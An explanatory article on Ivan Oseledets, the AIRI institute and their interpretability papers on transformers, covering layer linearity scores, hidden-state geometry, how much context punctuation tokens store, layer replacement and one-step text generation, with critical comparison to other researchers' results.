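# Ivan Oseledets and AIRI's research on the inner workings of transformers

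## The researchers, their papers and the parts of a transformer they study

Ivan Oseledets is a Russian mathematician and computer scientist who directs AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow. Since 2024 he has coauthored a series of papers on the inner workings of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which represent each piece of a text as a long list of numbers and process these lists through a stack of similar steps, called layers. Engineers know the arithmetic of each layer exactly, but they know much less about what the numbers represent or why a model needs as many layers as it has. The AIRI papers belong to interpretability, the field that studies such questions.

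### Oseledets and AIRI

Oseledets was born in 1983 and comes from a Moscow family of mathematicians. He graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2006, according to his biography on the *Invited Talks* page of DAMDID, a 2026 Russian conference on data analysis. He received his candidate's degree (roughly a PhD) in 2007 and the higher Russian doctorate in 2012, and joined the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in 2013.

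Oseledets is known for his work in numerical mathematics, above all for the tensor train format, a way of storing very large tables in little space. A table with ten values along each of ten dimensions has ten billion entries. The tensor train format stores small matrices instead and computes each entry as a product of ten of them, one for each coordinate. If the matrices are 5 by 5, except for a single row at the start and a single column at the end that make the product one number, the whole table needs only 2,100 stored numbers. The method works well when the table has enough regularity, as many tables from physics and chemistry do.

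Oseledets first approached language models as something else to compress. His ACL Anthology page, *Ivan Oseledets*, lists his papers at the main language-technology conferences, including a 2020 paper that puts a model's table of word vectors into tensor train form and a 2023 paper on training GPT models with the same format. Two later papers reduce the computing resources needed to adapt a trained model to a new task. One, *Run LoRA Run* (2025), reports speedups of 10% to 28% from reordering the same calculations.

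Sklyuev's October 2026 interview, *Иван Оселедец*, in a partner section of the business newspaper Vedomosti, introduces Oseledets as general director of AIRI, dean of the faculty of artificial intelligence at Moscow State University and professor of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Nikolaev reported on 18 November 2026, in *В МГУ появился Координационный совет по искусственному интеллекту*, that he sits on the university's new coordinating council for AI as head of that faculty. There is less evidence for his posts at Skoltech. DAMDID lists him as a full professor there and director of its Center for Artificial Intelligence Technologies, but the introduction to the Vedomosti interview doesn't mention Skoltech.

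AIRI is an autonomous non-profit organisation that does fundamental and applied research. In a May 2024 press release, it said that more than 150 researchers worked on its projects. AIRI works closely with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank's AI unit, SberAI, supported the research announced in that release, and the bank also backs AIRI's current project on small language models.

AIRI has been on the US sanctions list since August 2024, when the U.S. Treasury cited its neural networks "related to unmanned vehicles" in *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign*. Skoltech is also listed (OFAC, *Sanctions List Search*). The machine-learning conference NeurIPS refuses 2026 submissions from listed bodies and people affiliated with them, under its rules on *Institutional Eligibility*. Oseledets told Sklyuev that Russian science is not isolated, but that sanctions contradict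 the ideals of science and often hinder the work.

### Two teams and their papers

Oseledets does most of his interpretability work with two teams. Anton Razzhigaev, Matvey Mikhalchuk, Elizaveta Goncharova and Andrey Kuznetsov study the geometry of hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents one piece of text after a given layer, and the geometry is the pattern these lists form as points in space. Andrey Galichin, Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov, Oleg Rogov and Elena Tutubalina work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Razzhigaev and Polina Druzhinina have co-written papers with both teams.

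By year, the papers that matter here are these:

- **2024.** *The Shape of Learning*, by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk, Goncharova, Oseledets, Denis Dimitrov and Kuznetsov, measures how hidden states spread out in space. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, by the same six with Nikolai Gerasimenko, measures how much each layer changes them.
- **2025.** *LLM-Microscope*, by Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk, Temurbek Rahmatullaev, Goncharova, Druzhinina, Oseledets and Kuznetsov, looks for the context stored in single tokens and finds a surprising amount of it in punctuation. Gleb Mezentsev and Oseledets, in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, get a model to produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass from two specially trained vectors. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, propose a sparse autoencoder whose features stand closer to right angles to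 one another.
- **2026.** Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, a paper that circulated as a preprint in 2025 before the AAAI conference published it, search for features connected with reasoning. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov, Dontsov, Rogov, Tutubalina and Oseledets, asks what further training does to the features a model already has. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compare trained autoencoders with partly random ones.

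In the 2026 paper *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning*, Pavel Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina found that a model's confidence in its answer often jumps partway through its reasoning, and that stopping at the jump shortens the output considerably without reducing accuracy.

Oseledets is not first author on any of these papers. On the three geometry papers he is fourth of six, fifth of seven and sixth of seven, with Razzhigaev first and Kuznetsov last each time. On the sparse autoencoder papers he is last, except on *Sanity Checks*, where he is fifth of six. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work and the last is often the supervisor. This is only a convention, and readers can't tell from it who had which idea, so credit for the findings belongs to all the authors.

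Galichin and colleagues list Oseledets's affiliations as AIRI and Skoltech. In the version of *Sanity Checks* available in November 2026, Korznikov and colleagues print "AXXX" beside the names of all six authors. The other five also have a named institution, but Oseledets has only "AXXX".

### What the researchers say the work is for

In public Oseledets has mostly talked about saving computation. The May 2024 release announcing the work on near-linear layers carried a headline about a way to optimise large models by 10–15% without loss of quality. In the text, that figure is only the share of layers that can be replaced with lighter ones before a model starts to lose useful skills. Oseledets called the effect very counterintuitive and said it lets people use less computing power to run large language models. He added that the team had checked everything on small models and had yet to test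 large ones. Andrey Belevtsev, a senior vice-president of Sberbank, told AIRI that the possible saving in training was up to about 10%, and that the bank planned to test the idea and, if it worked, use it in its flagship models.

Oseledets's emphasis was the same in October 2026. When Sklyuev asked where Russian researchers could compete with the leading laboratories, he answered "everywhere", then singled out mathematical methods of machine learning and ways of making neural networks more efficient through faster computation, compression and more compact architectures. Asked how to make up for limited access to computing power, he said that many tasks don't need a huge model. He pointed to OCC-RAG, a family of AIRI models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They answer questions about a supplied text and, on such tasks, match models two to six times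 their size.

AIRI followed this at the end of November with OCC-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters for assistants that use software tools. CNews' *AIRI представил экономичную текстовую модель для агентных задач* (2026) reports that it beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5 of the same size by 2 to 4 points on general assistant tasks, by 8 to 12 on long web searches and by 18.6 on a memory test. These models are small and perform well, which is what Oseledets has been arguing for. But they are poor evidence that the interpretability papers have had practical benefits, because CNews says the model had extra training for agent tasks and doesn't mention any use of the findings about layers.

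His coauthors also cite safety as a reason for the work. Razzhigaev said in a 2025 release that understanding models would make them safer. Korznikov and colleagues write that interpretability could help people understand a model's safety mechanisms and reasoning, and spot signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its makers did not intend. To make a model cheaper, researchers need to know which parts are dispensable, and they can check by removing them. It is harder to check what the parts do, which they need to know to make a model safer.

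### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's starting vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, in a large table. In Gemma-2-2B, the Google model Korznikov and colleagues used for most of their tests, each vector has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Two numbers are enough to show the principle, so suppose the hidden state of the token "bank" is (2, 1).

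Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from other tokens: it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from their hidden states, and the weights depend on the hidden states themselves. If "river" came earlier in the sentence, this is where "bank" can pick that up. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. In the models that AIRI's geometry team mainly studies, called decoders, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the model's job is to predict what comes next. (Encoders, the other main type, read the whole text in both directions.)

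Each layer adds its output to its input, the current hidden state, through a design called a residual connection. If the hidden state for "bank" is (2, 1) and the first layer computes (0.1, −0.2), the new hidden state is (2, 1) + (0.1, −0.2) = (2.1, 0.8). If the second layer then computes (0.1, 0.3), the state becomes (2.2, 1.1). This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final sum at the last token to score every possible next token. The AIRI papers often use the word "embedding" for the hidden state at any depth, while many other researchers use it only for the starting vector.

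*The Shape of Learning* examines the anisotropy and intrinsic dimension of hidden states, which can be pictured as points in space. For example, if three tokens have the hidden states (2, 1), (4, 2.1) and (1, 0.4), these are anisotropic because they point in nearly the same direction. Their intrinsic dimension is about one because they lie close to a single line, so one number per token would describe them almost as well as two. In decoders, Razzhigaev and his coauthors found that anisotropy was highest in the middle layers. During training, intrinsic dimension first rose and then fell.

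The other idea the papers rely on is the linear map, which multiplies every token's vector by the same fixed matrix. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) turns the vector (2, 1) into (2.5, 1). The first number comes from multiplying the first row by the vector entry by entry and adding the products, which gives 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The second row gives 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to (5, 2). Mapping two vectors and adding the results also gives the same answer as adding the vectors first and then mapping the sum.

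A simple rule that breaks this pattern is to replace every negative number with zero. It turns (2, −1) into (2, 0) and (−2, 1) into (0, 1), which add up to (2, 1). But the two inputs add up to (0, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged, so no matrix can represent the rule. Feed-forward parts contain a rule like this or a smoother version of it. Attention is also nonlinear because its weights change with the text.

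Without such nonlinear steps, there would be no point in having many layers. If a second layer multiplies by the matrix B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), it takes the (2.5, 1) from before to (5, 3.5). Multiplying B by A first gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.5), which takes the original (2, 1) to (5, 3.5) in one step. In the same way, a single matrix can give the same result as any number of stacked matrices. Residual connections don't change this, because adding the input back to A's output is the same as adding 1 to each diagonal entry of A.

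The steps between a transformer's layers scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to linear maps. This attracted much attention because a model that writes working code would be expected to be far from linear. In the usual view, as AIRI described it in its 2024 release, strong models owe their strength to nonlinearity, while linear layers make a model simpler and more efficient to run but unable to handle complex tasks, such as learning unusual patterns in data.

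## "Your Transformer is Secretly Linear": near-linear steps between layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) obtained the 0.99 in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* by testing how well one fixed matrix can predict the hidden states after a layer from the hidden states before it. They call the result the linearity score. A layer can score high either because its computation is nearly linear or because it hardly changes the hidden states.

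### How to calculate the score

Suppose a model reads n tokens and each hidden state has d numbers. The hidden states before a layer form a table X with n rows and d columns, and those after it form a table Y of the same shape. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each column's average from that column, so that both tables are centred on zero.
2. Divide each table by its norm, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Both tables now have norm 1.
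3. Find the d-by-d matrix A that brings XA as close as possible to Y, meaning that the sum of the squared errors is as small as it can be.
4. Subtract that sum from 1.

The score is 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖², where the minimum is over all matrices A. The squared entries of Y add up to 1 after the second step, so the error is the share of the variation in Y that A leaves unexplained. The score is therefore the explained variance, or R², of an ordinary least-squares regression. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and at 0 the best matrix does no better than predicting the average every time.

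Like any regression, this one needs far more data points than free parameters. With 2,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,304 numbers, some matrix will nearly always fit perfectly, even if Y is pure noise, because each column of A has 2,304 adjustable entries and only 2,000 values to match. With n tokens and d dimensions, noise scores roughly d/n on average, so twice as many tokens as dimensions would still give about 0.5. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't state how many tokens they used, and they measure the error on the same tokens they used to fit A. However, they can't have used too few, because then their second measurement would also have been 1, and it wasn't.

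### What a score of 0.99 means

The scores were close to 1 in every decoder the team tested, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They fell considerably in the second measurement, when the team subtracted each layer's input from its output to leave only what the layer added.

For example, suppose a layer's output is 10% as long as its input, and no linear map can predict any of that output. If the input has squared length 1, the output has squared length 0.01. The two are unrelated, so their sum, the new hidden state, has squared length 1.01. The best matrix copies the input and misses the output completely, so the score is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. If the output were 50% as long as the input, the score would be 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.80.

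So a layer can be as nonlinear as possible and still score 0.99, provided that it adds little. The score also barely depends on what the layer does. If a linear map could predict half of the small output, the score would rise only to about 0.995. Subtracting the input removes this problem. The errors stay the same, because the best matrix for the difference is the old best matrix minus the identity, but they are now divided by 0.01 instead of 1.01, so the score in the example drops from 0.99 to 0. This second score is much closer to what people usually want to know when they ask whether a layer is linear.

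Razzhigaev and colleagues partly give this explanation themselves. They found that each layer's output was very small compared with the residual stream, and wrote that the linearity "is not as straightforward as it is initially estimated". *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half, except the last few, add far less relative to the residual stream than those in the first half. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) points out more generally that even a highly nonlinear feed-forward part produces an approximately linear layer if its output is small enough.

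The 0.99 score is still correct. The residual connection is a real and essential part of the model. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small Llama-style transformer that failed to train without it. Each hidden state is easy to predict from the previous one, but small changes add up across layers. If 24 consecutive layers each score 0.99 in the way described above, and their outputs are unrelated, the score from the first hidden state to the final one is only about 0.79.

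Razzhigaev and colleagues also noticed that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, the best matrix gives small errors for most tokens and large errors for a few. They suggest that rare features on those few tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour, an effect that an average over all tokens would hide.

### How linear the layers' own outputs are

Later researchers have measured the outputs alone, and their results vary widely. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to what whole layers add. In Mistral 7B, the explained variance rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last, while in GPT-2 it was about 0.95 throughout. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, looked only at the feed-forward parts and tested each fit on tokens he had not used to make it. In GPT-2, his results ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. Pythia-160m has the same size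 and nonlinear function as GPT-2, but its most linear layers are different ones, so Whipp concludes that training rather than design determines how linear each layer is.

Whipp also found that any score that weights everything by its variance can be almost perfect even when most of the output vector is hard to predict. The 0.996 is for GPT-2's third layer, where a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the output. For the typical number in the output vector, the linear fit explained only 0.16 of the variation.

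That matters because Salfati's results suggest that the model does not rely only on the high-variance directions. He restricted the hidden states in GPT-2's middle layers to the 64 directions, out of 768, with the most variation. These hold about 99% of the variation, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 524. Restricting hidden states is different from replacing a layer with a matrix, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the 1% missing from a score of 0.99 is unimportant.

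Another problem is that the paper's abstract calls near-linearity "exclusive to transformer decoders". According to the limitations section, the analysis mainly covers decoders and may not generalise to other types, so it can't show that encoders lack the property. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) had already used linear maps to approximate the final hidden states from those of earlier layers, in the encoder BERT as well as in GPT-2. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) found that linear maps missed 30 to 60% of the variance in the outputs of BERT's feed-forward parts. But they measured those outputs without the residual connection, so their figures can't be compared with the 0.99 either.

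### Linearity during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that average linearity gradually fell during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. When they fine-tuned seven models on four specific tasks, it rose in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.382. The two trends are not directly comparable, because the pretraining result includes the residual stream and the fine-tuning result leaves it out. The fall in pretraining could just mean that layers learn to add more to the residual stream.

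The team then tried to control linearity. They trained small models with the Mistral design on simple stories and textbook-style passages, and penalized each pair of adjacent layers whose hidden states pointed in different directions. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two hidden states, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The team multiplied the sum of these penalties by 0.5 and added it to the usual training loss.

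| Model | SuperGLUE mean | TinyStories grade |
|---|---|---|
| 150M parameters | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| 150M with penalty | 42.78 | 5.44 |
| 650M parameters | 43.33 | 5.39 |
| 650M with penalty | 46.06 | 6.08 |

SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the TinyStories grades are GPT-4's marks for stories the models completed. The SuperGLUE gains are weak evidence. Many of the tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With the penalty, the 650M model scored 50.00 on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and 55.23 on whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on BoolQ's yes/no questions rose from 48.50 to 57.50, which accounts for a third of the rise in the mean. The team doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The story grades are more convincing because they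 rose for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot at both model sizes.

Surprisingly, the penalty made the layers less linear. It pulls neighbouring hidden states together, and if they were identical, the identity matrix would predict one from the other perfectly, so one would expect the linearity score to rise. According to the paper's conclusion, the drop is in linearity without the residual part, which partly explains the result, since a layer can change the hidden state less and still have a less predictable output. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for the reduced variety between layers by doing more nonlinear processing, but they didn't test this. Another untested possibility is that the penalty mostly discourages simple, predictable changes, so a larger share of what remains is nonlinear.

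### Removing layers and saving computation

If a layer is close to linear, a single matrix might approximate it with a fraction of the computation. The team tried removing the most linear layers one after another, replacing them with their best-fitting matrices, and then training those matrices to imitate the original layers more closely (distillation). Perplexity rose less with replacement and distillation than with plain removal.

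AIRI claimed more in its press release than the paper supports. The release describes a study of 20 well-known open decoders. Its figure of 10 to 15% of layers isn't in the paper, which refers to removing "just a few layers" without significant harm. The paper reports only one benchmark result for pruning, on OPT-1.3B, and leaves open whether the method works on larger models. AIRI also wrote that information undergoes no nonlinear transformations between layers, but the paper's measurements without the residual part contradict this.

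Other researchers have since tried this on larger models. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced parts of Mistral-7B with linear maps, without retraining. Replacing 4 of the 32 layers, or 12.5%, lowered the average on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 66.1, a moderate loss in the middle of AIRI's range. Deleting four layers outright gave 65.5, so the linear maps added only 0.6 points, as one would expect if those layers' linearity scores came largely from copying their input. The maps helped more when more layers were replaced: with 12 gone, the average was 49.4 with the maps and 37.3 without.

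Erdogan and colleagues did much better by replacing only the attention parts. With eight replaced, the average was still 70.0 and the model generated text 20% faster. But deleting eight attention parts without replacing them gave almost the same average, 69.4.

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which cites the AIRI paper as prior work, makes a stronger case for the matrices. The method fits one linear map to replace a run of adjacent layers, keeps the residual connection, and merges the map into the weights of the layer before, so the model needs no extra parameters. Llama 3 8B kept 90.9% of its benchmark accuracy after 25% of its layers were replaced this way, compared with 82.5% for plain removal. Perplexity seriously worsened, from 3.1 to 15.9, but plain removal sent it above 2,200. The method also worked on CLIP, an image encoder, with small losses on most tests at 13%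 compression, which is another reason to doubt that the property is exclusive to decoders.

The damage tends to grow quickly because each replacement changes the hidden states that later layers receive. When Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a matrix, perplexity rose by 1.71 points, but replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151. He had calculated the later matrices for hidden states that the altered model didn't produce. Whipp found that even a single replacement can do serious damage. In a 160-million-parameter Llama-style model, a matrix explained 96% of the variance in the first feed-forward part's output, but using it raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41.

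Balogh replaced five of the 24 feed-forward parts in GPT-2 Medium with fixed matrices and recovered the original perplexity by briefly fine-tuning the remaining parts. With longer training, a version with four replacements improved on the original model by 13.5%, though an unaltered model with the same training improved by 14.8%. A version that could mix the matrix with the original feed-forward part did best, at 17.3%. So some of the nonlinearity in these models seems dispensable, but a high linearity score is not a reliable guide to which layers can be removed. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B matter for predicting the next token even though their outputs are small.

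### Reception and other meanings of "linear"

Oseledets said in AIRI's release that the preprint had overtaken work from Google, Microsoft, MIT and Adobe on the daily paper list of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and research. Most readers there were enthusiastic, and one began building a software library to reproduce the pruning. Another objected that a new paper from MIT had found features that are not linear, such as the days of the week, which a model can arrange in a circle. Replacing layers with matrices might destroy such structures.

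The reply was right that the two papers study different things. The MIT paper examines how a model arranges concepts within one layer's hidden states, while the linearity score describes the step from one layer to the next. A linear map can carry a circle of seven points to the next layer intact, perhaps rotated or stretched, so both findings can be true. The worry about damage is still reasonable.

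The residual stream causes similar confusion. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, points out that a hidden state is a sum of layer outputs but not a linear function of the previous hidden state. If a researcher adds a vector to a hidden state halfway through the model, every later layer receives a different input and computes something different, so the change at the end need not be that vector or any simple function of it. A score of 0.99 on ordinary text isn't enough to predict the result, because the best matrix describes only the hidden states that the model normally produces.

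*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses "linear" in yet another sense. It showed that for any given input text, one can write the whole calculation of several open models, up to 70 billion parameters, as a set of matrices, one for each input token. The rule that replaces negative numbers with zero is a simple example. It turns (2, −1) into (2, 0), and so does the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). It turns (−2, 1) into (0, 1), and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each input has a matrix that gives exactly the right answer, but no single matrix works for both.

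Golden does the same for a full transformer by freezing the nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights, at the values they take for one text. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output vector with an error of about one part in a million, but even a slightly different input needs new ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues instead fit one matrix to all tokens and accept some error, so Golden's result does not confirm theirs. Golden describes the models as strongly nonlinear overall, and in his method this nonlinearity appears as differences between the matrices for different texts.

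## How much context a single token holds

The linearity score doesn't show what the hidden states contain. Razzhigaev's team had begun to study the states themselves in *The Shape of Learning*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in 2024. The paper measures the shape of the cloud of points that the hidden states form. The team later studied how much of the preceding text each token stores.

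### The shape of the cloud

The team measured anisotropy in batches of at least 4,096 hidden states from Wikipedia text. They subtracted the average hidden state from each batch, then calculated the share of the remaining variation that lies along the direction with the most. The formula is σ₁² / (σ₁² + … + σₖ²), where each σ² is the amount of variation along one of k perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the largest. The three hidden states from the earlier example, (2, 1), (4, 2.1) and (1, 0.4), score 0.9999. Points spread evenly over thousands of dimensions would score close to 0.

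The team estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The more dimensions there are, the closer the ratio of the second distance to the first is to 1. In d dimensions, half the points should have a ratio below 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios.

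In decoders such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Falcon, anisotropy follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks in the middle layers. It varied much less from layer to layer in BERT and other encoders. During training, anisotropy in decoders rose and then levelled off. Intrinsic dimension, averaged over the layers, rose and then fell, and the models kept improving while it fell. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first spreads information out and then compresses it into more compact concepts. They didn't test this interpretation, and they note that the data or training settings may influence the pattern. The measurements combine thousands of tokens, so a few tokens with extremely large hidden states could account for much of the anisotropy.

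### The contextualization score

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tried to measure how much of the preceding text one token's hidden states contain. They run a text through a model and keep the token's hidden states from every layer. They train a small network to merge these states into one vector, and a copy of the model to rebuild the text before the token from that vector alone.

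The contextualization score is the loss of this reconstruction, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the copy assigns to the true text. Suppose the token is the comma in "After the storm," and the copy assigns the three words before it probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/16, so the loss is −ln(1/16), or about 2.77. A lower loss means the token stores more context.

The team trained this system on simple stories and textbook-style passages and applied it to Wikipedia. In all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average losses, and nouns had some of the highest. This makes sense because a decoder uses each token's hidden state to predict the next token, and after "the" it needs a lot of context to guess which noun will follow.

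However, the loss also depends on how predictable the earlier text is and, in the paper's formula, on how long it is. The copy is also trained on far more examples of commas than of any particular noun. Comparing each loss with that of a decoder that receives only the token's identity and position could separate stored context from these effects, but the paper reports no such baseline.

The team released its methods as an open-source toolkit with a web demo, also called LLM-Microscope. It shows each token's score on a colour scale, along with the nonlinearity of each step. The toolkit also includes the logit lens, an existing technique that applies the model's final scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers. When the team gave Llama 3 8B the German words for one to seven, the middle layers mostly predicted English words, and German words appeared in later layers. The team warns that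 the final scoring step may not accurately reflect what earlier layers do.

### Deleting the small words

If determiners and punctuation store important context, a model should do worse without them. The team deleted them from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k hides the facts needed for an answer in up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant book text. In one version, GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and") that it judged safe to remove. Llama 3 8B had these accuracies:

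| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Articles | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Stopwords | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| GPT-4o's selection | 0.403 | 0.360 |

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 0.25, so deleting both stopwords and punctuation removed 44% of the model's advantage over guessing. Most of that loss came from the stopwords. Deleting only the punctuation, which the paper's title emphasises, lowered the score by only 0.011.

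The results for articles fit the theory poorly. Determiners were among the tokens with the most context, yet deleting every article did not change Llama 3 8B's score on BABILong, where stored context should matter most, though the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.034. Deleting the tokens GPT-4o selected left Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0.308 on BABILong, compared with 0.322 when the team deleted all stopwords and punctuation. If the damage came from losing stored context, GPT-4o's smaller selection should have done less harm.

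Even a consistent drop wouldn't prove that the deleted tokens stored context. Many stopwords have their own meanings; "in" and "on", for example, describe different locations. Text without stopwords also differs from the text the model was trained on, which alone could lower its accuracy. The team didn't delete an equal number of other words for comparison.

### The link with linearity

The paper's abstract describes a "strong correlation" between context and linearity, meaning that tokens that store more context tend to change more linearly from layer to layer. The correlation coefficients for 13 models range from 0.050 in Llama 3 8B to 0.561 in Gemma-2-9B, with a median of 0.367. The squared coefficient is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which is 31% in Gemma-2-9B, 13% at the median and 0.25% in Llama 3 8B. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3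 8B has a coefficient of 0.328, so the correlation can change greatly without any change in the model's design.

Word frequency might explain part of the link. The matrix with the smallest total error tends to fit common tokens best, because they make up so much of the data. The decoder is also trained most on these tokens. Commas could therefore score well on both measures even if linearity were unrelated to storing context.

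### Changing hidden states directly

A trained decoder may recover information that the original model never uses. To find out what the model relies on, researchers can change a token's hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, tested how much small versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma rely on punctuation. They first fine-tuned the models to judge whether statements follow from a few facts and rules. Then, one layer at a time, they set the hidden states of full stops and question marks to zero, and counted those tokens as necessary if accuracy collapsed. They also set everything except those tokens to zero, and counted the tokens as sufficient if accuracy stayed high. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

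In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough. But the question comes at the end of these prompts, and a decoder computes its answer at the last token, so another token there might have worked just as well.

Chauhan and colleagues found better evidence of storage by replacing the hidden state of the first full stop with one from a different text. When they did this at DeepSeek's layer 4, about 60% of its answers were what one would expect if the prompt had contained the other text's first sentence. At other layers the figure was about 20%. So a full stop can carry the content of a sentence, at least in this model and task. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

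Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a comparison that the deletion tests lacked. They replaced all punctuation within a certain distance before a target word with newlines and measured how far the word's probability fell. They then replaced the same number of random content words. Punctuation mattered more than content words at 1 of 21 distances in Llama 3.2 1B, and at none of the 20 distances in GPT-2 or the 21 in OPT-1.3B. Prepositions mattered more than content words at 16 of 21 distances in OPT but at none in Llama.

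This counts against the idea that punctuation has a special role in all models, but it doesn't rule out that punctuation stores context. Content words have more meaning of their own to lose, and the newlines might store context instead. The estimates also varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs.

In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose the function token hypothesis, that very common tokens, such as "the", commas and newlines, reactivate the most useful features of the earlier text and so determine what comes next. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into about a million features. In a middle layer, the ten most common tokens together activated 76% of the features, and the full stop alone activated 51%. But a token was counted as activating a feature if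 it did so even once in 5 million tokens of text, so common tokens had far more chances than rare ones.

Zhang and colleagues also changed hidden states directly. When they added a "Russia" feature to the newline at the end of the prompt "Where is Mount Fuji?", the model answered "Russia". When they added features for the UK and for speaking Chinese, the model gave the Chinese name for the UK. So the last token's hidden state strongly influences the answer, but this could be due to its position, as with GPT-2's question mark.

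The results also depend on the choice of autoencoder. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares two kinds on Gemma-2-2B and reports that their results agreed for only 29% of function-word pairs, compared with 48% for content words. A function word's feature could be necessary in one autoencoder and redundant in the other.

### Hundreds of tokens from two vectors

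In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) left the model unchanged and trained its input. Earlier researchers had made unmodified models generate up to 1,568 tokens from one trained vector, but one token at a time, as usual. Mezentsev and Oseledets wanted to generate the whole text in a single pass.

The input is made of trained vectors rather than real words. One vector, e, comes first, followed by enough copies of another, m, to match the length of the target text. The researchers adjusted the two vectors for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict the right token at every position. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text, or 512 tokens of random words, with at least 99% accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B reached 362 and 256, while Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size, reached only about 130 and 90.

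The method failed even on two-token texts when all the input vectors were copies of a single vector. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. Llama models use position only to set the weights, so identical inputs give identical hidden states, and the model predicts the same token everywhere. A different vector at the start solves this, because each position can give it a different share of the attention. This explanation is simpler than the one Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest, which is that the model may need a separate first token as an "attention sink", a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning.

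The two vectors have plenty of room for the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, each has 4,096 numbers, so together they have more than 11 for every token reproduced. It is more surprising that a model trained to predict one token at a time can produce all the tokens at once. Decoding this way was on average 279 times faster than generating the text token by token from a trained vector, but Mezentsev and Oseledets could fit only about half as much information into the vectors. The method doesn't speed up writing new text, because the vectors can only be trained for text that already exists.

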